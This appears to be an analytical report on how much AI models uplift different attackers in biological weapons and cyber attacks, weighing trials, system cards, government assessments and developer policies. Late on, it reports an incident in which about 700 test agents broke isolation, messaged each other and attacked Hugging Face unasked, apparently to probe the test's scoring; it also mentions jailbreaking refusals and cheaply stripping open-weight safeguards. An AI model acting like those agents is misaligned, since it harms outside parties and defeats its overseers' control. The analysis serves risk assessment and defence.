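The teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the teams without one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). A standard calculation from the published scores gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. The study was therefore too small to rule out modest help, but it is evidence against a large effect. A plan needed a score of 7 to count as satisfactory, and an extra 0.8 points would have left the average plan well short of that.

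The members' backgrounds seemed to matter more than the models. RAND also ran two teams that had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 despite having a model. A third extra team, skilled at getting around a model's refusals, scored 5.24, the highest of all. However, its success in biology came mainly from careful reading of published research. Its plan also skipped the joint review, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would have put it behind the best of the original 12.

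Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its result reflects its safeguards as well as its knowledge. Model B answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. One team using model B said it had been getting the information it needed, but then received the lowest score of the 12.

The exercise also left out most of what makes a terrorist group's work difficult. RAND supplied the cause, the resources and the decision to use biology. The members had no reason to fear arrest or one another, and nobody had to obtain or grow anything. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only planning, and that carrying out a plan would probably be harder. Aum never lacked plans. Its leaders continued after the mice survived, and a higher-scoring plan would not have led them to stop.

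The teams were also very small. A team of three falls in Zhang's lowest tier of organisation and would count as a lone wolf under Righetti's definition, so the exercise is arguably better evidence about lone wolves than about a group like Aum.

People have nevertheless drawn broad and opposing conclusions from the RAND study. Walsh (2024) quotes RAND as concluding that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor, which is much more than 12 written plans can establish. Sundaram reads the same study as suggesting that models could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge, but the study did not measure tacit knowledge.

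### More recent evidence

In a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reach a very different conclusion from Mouton and colleagues, that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The models had improved since 2023, but the question had also changed, from whether teams with a model wrote better plans to what guidance a model could give a motivated user. The larger trials since then, such as Active Site's, have also tested people working individually, so they can't show whether a model helps a group divide work, keep a secret or survive the loss of a member.

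The most direct recent evidence on real groups comes from interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, which Bergen reports were conducted by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, for a study published in July 2026. The former members said the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but they described no work on weapons of mass destruction. This shows that terrorist groups will use AI for operations as well as propaganda, and it fits the view that these groups mostly want help with weapons they already trust. Interviews can't establish how much the AI improved the attacks.

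Boko Haram also had help learning to use AI. Members of the Islamic State came to train its militants in person, which is how Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect a group to acquire a new skill.

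## State programmes

A government that wants a biological weapon can hire hundreds of specialists, keep a laboratory open for decades and stop its own police from interfering, none of which Aum Shinrikyo could do. It does not need a language model to explain a textbook. Experts disagree about whether a model would give it anything more valuable, and Richard Moulange of CLTR has defended both main answers.

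Moulange co-wrote the 2024 CLTR study whose tiers Righetti's ladder follows. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said it had concluded that AI would help attackers in the middle of the ladder most. Novices would usually fail even with help, and the most capable groups had little to gain, because the Soviet Union could already make pandemic viruses in the 1980s. But Moulange answered "Deeply, deeply worried" when the host, Rob Wiblin, asked how much people should worry about AI helping Russia, Iran or North Korea to build worse weapons.

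### Where the limit on harm lies

His two views are compatible because the study made an exception for pathogens much worse than any known virus. A state that already has the known agents gains little from AI if no weapon can be worse than those agents. But if a worse one is possible, even a small increase in the state's chance of making it might matter a great deal.

Suppose a state has a 95% chance of producing a known virus that would kill a million people, and a model raises this to 97%. Expected deaths rise by 20,000, or about 2%. Now suppose the state could also attempt an engineered virus that would kill 50 million, and the model raises its chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. That adds 450,000 expected deaths. Two analysts who agreed on how much the model helps with the known virus would therefore call the uplift trivial or alarming depending on whether they included the engineered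 one.

The reassuring answer also assumes that the state is already close to the limit. This was plausible for the Soviet Union but is much less so for North Korea. Moulange relies on the US State Department's annual arms control reports, in which the department says that Russia, Iran and North Korea have all pursued biological weapons in recent years. The department credits China with impressive capabilities but does not say that it has an active programme. As Moulange reads the reports, North Korea still can't do everything that the most sophisticated weapons developers might want. A model could help such a state catch up without helping anyone invent anything new. The passage on North Korea has grown longer over the years, though Moulange grants that the department may simply be disclosing more. The longer passage is not evidence about AI in either case.

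Moulange also complains that threat modelling "has been wrong for a while", but for a different reason. He argues that developers have focused too much on novices, who are cheap to recruit for trials, and too little on people with PhDs. He and Wiblin mostly left states aside in their conversation.

### Whether AI can do worse than nature

Known agents can already kill very large numbers of people. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra compares about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19 with 50 to 100 million from the influenza pandemic of 1918, and 300 to 500 million from smallpox during the twentieth century. Someone who thinks that no state can make an agent worse than those found in nature may still regard a state programme as extremely dangerous, and claim only that AI adds little to the danger.

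Moulange's best evidence against a natural limit concerns bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. By his account, researchers at the Arc Institute further trained Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, on about 15,000 phages and used it to write new phage genomes. Many of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. The most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature, and some outperformed the best natural phages.

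The experiment shows that evolution had not found the best possible phage. It is weaker evidence about human pandemics, because researchers can grow a phage and measure how well it kills bacteria, but a weapons programme could not learn how an engineered virus spreads through a population without releasing it. The designers would also have to improve several properties together. Moulange accepts some trade-off between how easily a virus spreads and how often it kills, but points out that it is not exact, so a virus could both spread more easily and kill more often than known ones.

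Other specialists doubt that AI could help even a state this much. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes the view that designing viruses is so hard that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that producing one would take too much top expertise even for governments. Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who have experience designing synthetic viruses, are among the biologists the article criticises as too dismissive.

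Its own author, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, takes a middle position and thinks that current tools cannot invent a virus from nothing but already beat experts at some of the design work involved in changing an existing one. The main example is a small biotechnology company that spent months using AI models to alter a harmless virus to carry therapeutic DNA into the brain, and succeeded in mice. A state could easily afford work on that scale, as could some universities.

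If this is right, neither premise is quite true as stated. A state could exceed the known agents by modifying them, and the result would still be recognisably related to a virus doctors have seen before. The article concludes that the best defence is being able to fight pandemics of known viruses. That conclusion would be less reassuring if small modifications defeated existing drugs, and the author thinks moderately skilled people can now achieve this with some viruses.

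The strongest case for AI uplift to the most capable attackers involves mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. They would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Moulange reports that people often put a viable one more than ten years away, and that the geneticist George Church fears AI could bring this below ten. The task is so hard that weaker attackers would fail with or without AI. Wiblin suggested that only a state would be close enough to success for a model to make a difference, and Moulange added the very best academic laboratories.

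### What past programmes got for their money

The belief that states have little to gain from AI rests partly on the assumption that staff, laboratories and money are what a weapons programme needs. Past programmes varied widely in all three, and Righetti's cost estimates range from $30 million for South Africa to $35 billion for the Soviet Union.

Moulange thinks the Soviet Union's well-funded programme very likely did eventually produce viable weapons, including smallpox in very large quantities. But the funding did not prevent delays, such as the five-year delay at the Stepnogorsk anthrax plant.

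For a programme like this, uplift would mostly mean saving time. If a model had halved the three years that Stepnogorsk spent adapting the process to its site, the plant would have been ready about 18 months sooner. A study that recorded only whether the plant succeeded would find no uplift, because the plant succeeded without a model. It is hard to say whether a model could have saved that much time. A model that could answer questions about each failed batch would have been better than written instructions, but probably worse than the designers who came to help in person.

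If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that poor management and secrecy hold programmes back, then rich states have had plenty of room to improve, contrary to the claim that they already have everything they need. But AI might not give them what they lack, because officials who forbid two teams to talk to each other are unlikely to let them share a model that stores information about both teams' work.

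Smaller programmes, which could not hire every specialist they wanted, may have had more to gain from a model. Righetti's figures can't settle this because they cover only what the programmes cost, not what stopped them.

The baseline for today's programmes is harder still to establish. Paxton and Yassif observe in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* that the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975, has no mechanism for monitoring or enforcement. Much of the relevant research can serve either medicine or weapons, so outsiders struggle to tell what a country is doing and why. Experts who don't know what a state could do before a new model was released can't judge with much confidence what the model adds.

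### What Anthropic says about well-resourced attackers

Anthropic publicly expressed growing concern about state programmes during 2026. Zhang reports that in February the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the next capability threshold. It still released the model under its existing AI Safety Level 3 protections (Anthropic, *System Card* for Opus 4.6, 2026).

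Anthropic was admitting uncertainty, not reporting that the model would help a state. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A sceptic could say that Anthropic had only failed to prove that the model would not help a state.

That reply does not answer Anthropic's June statement about Claude Mythos 5. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic places the model below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but says in the same passage that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

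These two judgements are compatible because they answer different questions. The first question is how much the model helps, and the second is whether it helps enough, and with the right thing, to make a new kind of weapon feasible. CB-2 is about replacing rare expert talent, which Anthropic called in September "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". A model could therefore help a state programme a great deal and still fall short of CB-2.

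Suppose a programme would take four years to produce a known pathogen. It has only a 1% chance of designing a new one, because it lacks a specialist that few countries could supply. A model that cut the time to two years and raised the chance to 2% would help significantly. But it would not replace the missing specialist, and the new weapon would remain almost as unlikely as before.

This threshold depends on Anthropic being right about what limits a programme. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that organisation matters as much as expertise, a model could replace the rare expert and the programme might still fail, so the threshold would overstate the danger. It could also understate the danger from a state that already employs the rare experts, which doesn't need to replace them but might reach a novel weapon sooner because a model made them faster. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*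 says the company assesses whether models can substitute for experts or "meaningfully accelerate" them, which would cover that case, though how much acceleration counts is a matter of judgement.

Some of Anthropic's other conclusions barely concern states. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, calls the uplift limited for attackers who "otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons". A government with a working programme already has that ability, so this conclusion isn't evidence about Russia, though it might apply to a state that was just starting a programme.

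Anthropic acted before the threshold was reached. HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet, reports that the company considered its earlier biology safeguards insufficient because it was concerned about "well-resourced malicious actors". Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Fable 5, the version for general use, passes many biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

All of this evidence is indirect, coming from written tests, expert opinion and trials with individual scientists. There is no obvious way to improve on it because, as Moulange remarks, members of a weapons programme would not agree to join a randomised trial. He thinks Anthropic's trials support CLTR's prediction about the middle of the ladder, since biologists with PhDs did much better with Claude Opus 4.5 than without it. But those trials measured people writing plans over a short period, and a state's advantage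 is that it can put hundreds of people to work for years.

### Why refusals and bans do not stop a state

Safeguards like Fable 5's are based on the assumption that the attacker has to use the developer's service. A lone novice may well have no better option, but a state has several.

A state programme can train its own model or download an open-weight one, which anyone can copy and run on their own computers. Zhang explains that the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor or ban its users, or recall the model. He cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. An open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting.

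An open-weight model may have been trained to refuse dangerous requests, but that is a small obstacle. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a study in which Guerra's team tested several such models. The team found that the models had capabilities comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra concludes that many capable actors could remove them. She adds that getting information from a model is one small step in a long process, which is a reason not to treat a model without safeguards as a weapon in itself.

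A state can also try to use the closed models while hiding its identity. War on the Rocks reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show that people with worrying questions try to get round location-based restrictions, but they are not evidence of state programmes, because people who hide their location are not necessarily government agents. Intelligence services have more practice than most at getting round such restrictions. Moulange adds that the more capable groups are also better able to attack AI companies' computer systems, which might let them steal a model.

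Refusals still have some value against a state. They may force it to use a model six months or a year behind, and failed attempts to use the better one can alert the developer. But a year's delay matters little to a programme that expects to last a decade. The delay matters more if the newest models can do something in biology that the older ones can't, but only until open-weight models catch up.

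### From denying information to deterring its use

If a government can get the information anyway, the remaining option is to deter it from using the weapon. *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (RAND, August 2026) includes deterrence in a strategy of nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one extends the screening of people who buy biological materials. Two aim to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs between companies and governments. The last three aim to deter attacks through early warning, identifying who was responsible and responding quickly to an outbreak.

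RAND argues that different attackers call for different measures. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the RAND team defined six types of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state nearly equal to the United States in AI and the life sciences. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter, and state programmes are the reverse. Other governments can threaten a state's territory, its economy or its leaders' hold on power, but such threats mean little to someone who expects to die in the attack.

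According to RAND's key takeaways, reprinted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, well-resourced attackers such as states "might be immune to access controls". The alternative is to raise the losses they expect and lower the value of attacking. Suppose a government values a successful attack at 10 units, and would lose 100 if others identified it and retaliated. With a 5% chance of identification, the attack is worth 5 units, but with a 20% chance it is worth minus 10. Better forensic work, by raising the chance of identification, can therefore change the decision without making the weapon harder to build. A quick medical response could also change it. If vaccines halved the value of the attack to 5 units, a 5% chance of identification would cancel the gain.

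Some historical evidence suggests that governments respond to such considerations. An article in War on the Rocks draws on Michelle Bentley's argument that disgust at biological weapons has kept states from using the ones they had, and adds that an outbreak might also harm the attacker. The Soviet leadership did not use its biological weapons in peacetime, but it did plan to use them, according to Moulange in a large-scale war with the United States. In such a war, retaliation would already have begun, so the threat of it would have done little to deter their use.

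Deterrence also requires other countries to know whom to blame. The Biological Weapons Convention's lack of monitoring makes this difficult, and the spread of AI may make it harder. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center calls deterrence "increasingly insufficient", whether by punishment or by denial (persuading an attacker that an attack would fail), because abilities once limited to state programmes are reaching new actors. The argument is mainly about those new actors, but a government that released a virus would also find it easier to deny responsibility if dozens of groups could have made it.

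Accidents are a further problem because threats of retaliation cannot deter them. Guerra lists laboratory leaks among the possible sources of a future pandemic. If AI encourages a state to make and store more dangerous viruses, the risk of a leak rises even if its leaders never intend to use them. Rapid response would help after a leak, but identifying the culprit would come too late.

RAND's strategy is based on reasoning about hypothetical attackers, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It also covers only events at least ten times as bad as COVID-19. A state might prefer a much smaller attack, such as a local one that it could plausibly deny, and the balance between blocking and deterring could differ for such attacks. For the events the strategy does cover, timing may be the greatest weakness. Guerra told Axios, in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "luckily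 most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". But ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of the nine defences would take more than four years to build, and Epoch's estimate implies that a state will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed models within about a year.

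## The same question in cyber attacks

In a biological attack, someone has to carry out the instructions at a lab bench, but a cyber attack has no such physical stage. A model that writes working code has already produced the tool, and a model with access to a computer can use it too. Differences in hands-on skill should therefore matter much less, but uplift still varies a good deal between attackers because they also differ in what they want, whom they target and how many people they employ.

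Security analysts usually picture three kinds of attacker. Unskilled people run ready-made tools against whatever they can find, for amusement, politics or small sums. Criminal groups want money and will take it from almost anyone. State teams spy or prepare sabotage, usually against assigned targets.

### Where the bottlenecks move

Cyber attackers need to find a flaw in the victim's systems, run many operations at once, stay hidden and turn access into money, rather than acquire laboratory skill and materials. An unskilled attacker often fails to find a flaw that his tools can exploit. A criminal gang can usually get in somewhere, but it can handle only a few intrusions at a time and then has to negotiate with victims and launder the proceeds. A state team doesn't need a ransom, but one careless step can expose years of work.

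If each member of a ten-person gang runs one intrusion a month, and one intrusion in ten ends in a payment, the gang collects one payment a month. A model that doubled the success rate would raise that to two payments. A model that let each member run ten intrusions at once would raise it to ten, or to five if haste halved the success rate. But if the gang could negotiate with only three victims a month, it would collect three payments whether or not the success rate fell. Running ten intrusions at once would not help a novice who can't get in anywhere, and it could harm a state team that needs to enter one ministry unnoticed.

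The number of attempts matters more in cyber attacks than in biology because attackers can retry sooner. A failed attempt to make a virus can take months, but an attacker whose intrusion fails may lose only minutes before trying the next company. An uplift trial that measured only the chance of success in a single attempt would miss much of what a criminal gains from AI.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

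*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, contains one of the most precise gradings of cyber attackers. It covers only the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. A thief who has them can run his own copy. The report defines five levels of "operational capacity".

| Level | Type of operation | People | Time | Budget |
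|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One amateur | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | About ten | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | About 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | About 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

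Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the researchers identified 38 distinct routes to the weights and estimated how feasible each was for each category of attacker. They also defined five levels of security, so a developer can say which attackers its defences would stop. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same levels to the theft of research ideas, which are harder to guard because some can leak in a short conversation.

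RAND's levels grade operations rather than organisations. The same intelligence agency may work at level 4 on routine operations and at level 5 on those its government considers a high priority. Grading operations avoids the difficulty with al-Qaeda, whose income and most famous attack belong on different rungs of Righetti's ladder.

However, the levels describe an attack on one well-guarded target. A ransomware gang that can choose from 10,000 companies only needs to beat the weakest. The levels are also measured partly in people and months, which a model might replace. If one professional with a model could do what previously took ten people several months, he would move from level 2 to level 3 without learning anything. Such a change in level would be a reasonable way to express cyber uplift, provided he could also match the syndicate's infrastructure.

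### Why a test score is not a risk

Developers and researchers mostly measure whether a model can solve security problems. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that such a score covers only part of a risk assessment. A full assessment also has to cover which attackers would adopt the capability, how often they would use it and how much harm they would do.

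They list four reasons an attacker might adopt a tool: it cuts costs, lets him run more operations, requires little expertise or helps him evade defences. Cost matters most to criminals, scale to criminals and states, and ease of use to opportunists with little experience. The harm then depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and whether it lets more people attack.

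Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing (sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malicious software). The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though language models can write fluent phishing emails cheaply and ChatGPT had been available since November 2022. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the bottleneck. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing a model's emails are does not measure the skill those scammers need.

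The inference is plausible, but counts of reported attacks can't show whether each email became more effective. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the models.

They then tested three leading models of the time, including GPT-4, on 100 neutrally worded technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask during an intrusion. The models answered between 90% and 99% of the questions. Two were right slightly more than half the time, and the third was right a third of the time. Although the models rarely refused and gave many correct answers, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rate the risk as moderate, because a chat assistant speeds up known techniques without allowing a dramatic increase in scale, and because complete novices still could not carry out a whole attack.

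Their verdict was about the situation at the time, and they said what would change it. They would worry more about a freely downloadable model that scored much higher, or about tools that automated the work after a break-in, since these would save labour and allow more operations. They also acknowledged the objection that nobody can predict which capabilities attackers will adopt. That is a good reason to test widely and early, but it doesn't make a test score an estimate of harm.

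### Official ratings by type of attacker

In January 2024, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The report rates the uplift expected over two years for three classes of attacker, on a scale that rises from "minimal" through "moderate" and "uplift" to "significant".

| Step | Highly capable states | Capable states, firms that sell to states, organised criminals | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
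|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant |
| Malicious software and ways to exploit flaws | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate |
| Moving through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The pattern resembles the one in biology. Novices gain most at the start of the attack, "from a low base", but gain nothing when they have to find their way through an unfamiliar network. The most capable states could gain in a way the middle group could not, by training their own model, because they may be the only attackers with enough high-quality malicious code to do so.

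In one row of its table, NCSC rates novices' uplift in malicious software as moderate. This is hard to reconcile with the surrounding text, where NCSC says that any limited uplift in this area will probably go only to attackers who are already capable. NCSC may be assuming that novices will buy AI tools from skilled criminals, as it expects elsewhere in the assessment. If so, novices' uplift depends on the market for these tools as well as on the model, and a trial that only gave novices a chatbot would not detect that uplift.

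The ratings also partly conflict with Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view of phishing, since NCSC expected the greatest uplift at the step that Lukošiūtė and Swanda thought was not the bottleneck. None of their 100 questions covered gaining initial access, so their test can't resolve the conflict. Both could be right if models made deception easier for people who still lacked other things they needed for an attack.

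In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* moved the emphasis to finding and exploiting flaws in software. The NCSC judged that only highly capable states could make full use of AI in advanced operations, while skilled criminals would sell AI tools as a service to novices. It thought advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027, and expected skilled people to remain involved.

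Official warnings have since become more urgent. In an April 2026 letter to businesses, reposted by the blog afludiary (2026), two British ministers wrote that the most serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals and that this was "now shifting". In November, NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, singled out China as the state best placed to use AI against British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The ministers were describing a drop in the skill attackers need, while Horne was describing a state whose capability was already close to the highest level. By December, NCSC had published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

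### A state-linked campaign

In cyber security, unlike in biology, analysts can compare these forecasts with real attacks. *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that Anthropic attributed with high confidence to the Chinese state. In September 2025 the group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for a handful of decisions in each operation.

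If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. A test of whether the model knew anything the group didn't would miss this gain in scale. The group relied largely on standard, widely available tools. The gain was probably smaller in practice because Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented findings, and people had to check its work. The campaign shows that attackers used a model, but the size of the uplift is unclear because nobody outside the group knows how many organisations it would have entered without one.

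The case also qualifies the argument that a state can ignore a developer's safeguards because it can run its own model. This group chose a commercial service, presumably because it was better or more convenient, and the developer noticed. Other states may be running their own models instead. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining open-source models, which they can use without a developer monitoring them.

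### Novices and criminals

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 contains a clear example of the unskilled attacker. A person in Britain sold ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200, although he seemed unable to build or repair its more complex parts without Claude. In another case, a single operator used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

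The ransomware seller shows that someone without technical knowledge can profit from a model's help. In biology, most of the trial participants who got good advice still had to learn to do the work, but this man could sell what the model wrote. The extortionist gained in scale, handling alone a number of victims that might otherwise have required a gang. But a developer can report only the misuse it catches on its own service, so these cases can't show how many novices tried and failed, or how many succeeded with another company's model.

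Anthropic's later data suggest a new difference between attackers, which is how much of an attack they hand over to a model. Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by MITRE. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue had no entry for the behaviour that distinguished the most dangerous users, who let a model direct a whole attack and change course without a person's involvement.

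The law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that classifying attackers by past skill may no longer be reliable. This seems right for judging what someone can do once inside a network. It is less persuasive for motive, money and choice of target, because a model doesn't supply these and they still separate a ransomware gang from an intelligence service.

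Most victims have weak defences, which favours attackers who don't mind whom they attack. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through exposed applications, phishing, misuse of genuine accounts or remote-access services. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* likewise reports that most successful attacks still exploit known flaws, weak passwords and human error. A criminal gains a lot from a model that searches thousands of companies for such openings. A state team with one hardened target gains less, although even important organisations often leave known flaws unrepaired.

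### Models alone on a practice network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models without a human attacker. It built practice networks, or "ranges", on which a model has to link many steps into one attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports results on a simulated company network with 32 steps. With the same amount of computing, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for one from February 2026. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts.

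The trend on shorter tasks is similar. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends.

These results measure ability, not uplift, since nobody attempted the same network with and without a model. They still matter for the unskilled attacker, because a model that can do every step leaves him few chances to make a mistake. The researchers also found that a tenfold increase in computing improved results by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator. Money and access to the model could therefore limit such an attacker more than skill does.

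The ranges had no defenders to detect and expel the intruder, so a state team can learn little from them about staying hidden. They also didn't test whether anyone could make money from the access. Their closest real counterpart is a small, poorly defended company, whose most likely attacker is a criminal. The range results therefore don't refute NCSC's forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, though they probably come closer to doing so than NCSC expected.

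### An attack with no human attacker

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to OpenAI's own AI agents, which are models that can take actions on a computer. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible.

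The agents had been taking part in a test of their cyber abilities. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody had asked for. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

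The agents fit none of the usual pictures of an attacker, because they had no customer, cause or government behind them. By headcount, 700 agents would fall between RAND's fourth and fifth levels, but the attack lasted only from 11 to 13 July, which would put it on the first. A workforce that a developer can copy at will is hard to place on a scale based on people and months.

"Uplift" does not fit well either, because no person was attempting the task. Without the agents there would have been no attack, so calculating relative uplift would mean dividing by zero. OpenAI was using the model, but not for help with the intrusion. Comparing a world in which the agents run with one in which they don't would still give the added expected harm, but that figure measures the danger of running a system rather than of giving someone access to it.

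The incident is indirect evidence about uplift only to the extent that a criminal could direct such agents. A criminal who could direct 700 of them would be formidable, but agents that abandon their assigned task to investigate the scoring might not follow his instructions reliably. Nobody controlled this attack, so it provides little evidence of how well a person could control one.

Rare intent also doesn't protect against AI agents in the same way it does against people. Few people want to carry out a serious attack, and they mostly decide independently of one another. Agents built on the same model and given similar tasks are likely to behave alike, and more than half of those in the test joined in. Righetti estimates the risk from people by multiplying the number who are capable by a small, fixed chance of malice. This method would work poorly for agents, because the risk would depend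 much more on their task, their training and what they could access.

Checks on users would not have helped, because there was no malicious user to identify. The relevant safeguards are isolation of the test environment and human monitoring. The British government has committed £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit that will monitor and respond to uncontrolled AI bots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. Its staff will need threat models that do not start from the attacker's identity.

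## Why the attacker is often left unstated

Nearly all developers' safety policies set capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks, so they are an obvious place to look for a description of the attacker. Zhang read the policies of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026 and copied out every phrase that described who might misuse a model. Four of the policies contained no such phrase.

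### What the policies specify

| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a non-subject matter expert" | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge |
| Anthropic | Known weapons: people with a basic technical background. Novel weapons: moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and stronger groups | Nobody |
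| G42 | Someone with introductory biology experience | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | "low to medium resourced actors" | "well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | An expert, or a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | A range from low-skilled people to a well-resourced, highly skilled group | Nobody (expert teams appear only as a yardstick) |
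| Microsoft | A medium-skilled person or an expert with a PhD | A range from a low-skilled person to a well-resourced expert |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant background, experts, terrorists | "unilateral actors", "professional hackers" |
| Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia, xAI | Nobody | Nobody |

Anthropic and Meta had revised their policies that same month, and other developers have probably changed theirs since, so the table shows the policies as of that date. A threshold's wording can change even when its name stays the same. In September, Anthropic described its higher weapons threshold as functionally replacing rare expert talent. It stated what a model would supply but not who would receive it, though it may still have had the same teams in mind.

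Seven of the eight policies that describe an attacker for these weapons include someone with limited or moderate training. The exception is Google DeepMind's, which grades people by resources rather than skill. Only Anthropic and Meta describe a well-resourced group. None of the phrases in that column mentions a state, although Anthropic's "strongest and most plausible threat actors" could include one.

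The labels are also inconsistent. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a "basic" background, while Microsoft gives much the same education as an example of medium skill. Under OpenAI's definition, a biology graduate would be a "novice". A reader comparing only the labels could easily think the three policies described people with different backgrounds.

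Other terms are not defined. OpenAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, don't say what makes someone an "expert", though Microsoft says that its expert has a PhD in a related field. Zhang found nobody who explained what "well-resourced" means. Aum Shinrikyo was well resourced by the standards of terrorism, but the Soviet biological programme cost nearly 600 times as much as the cult's weapons. Magic's policy is more exact about its undergraduate, giving a level of skill, a deadline and a budget, so someone could design a test around that attacker.

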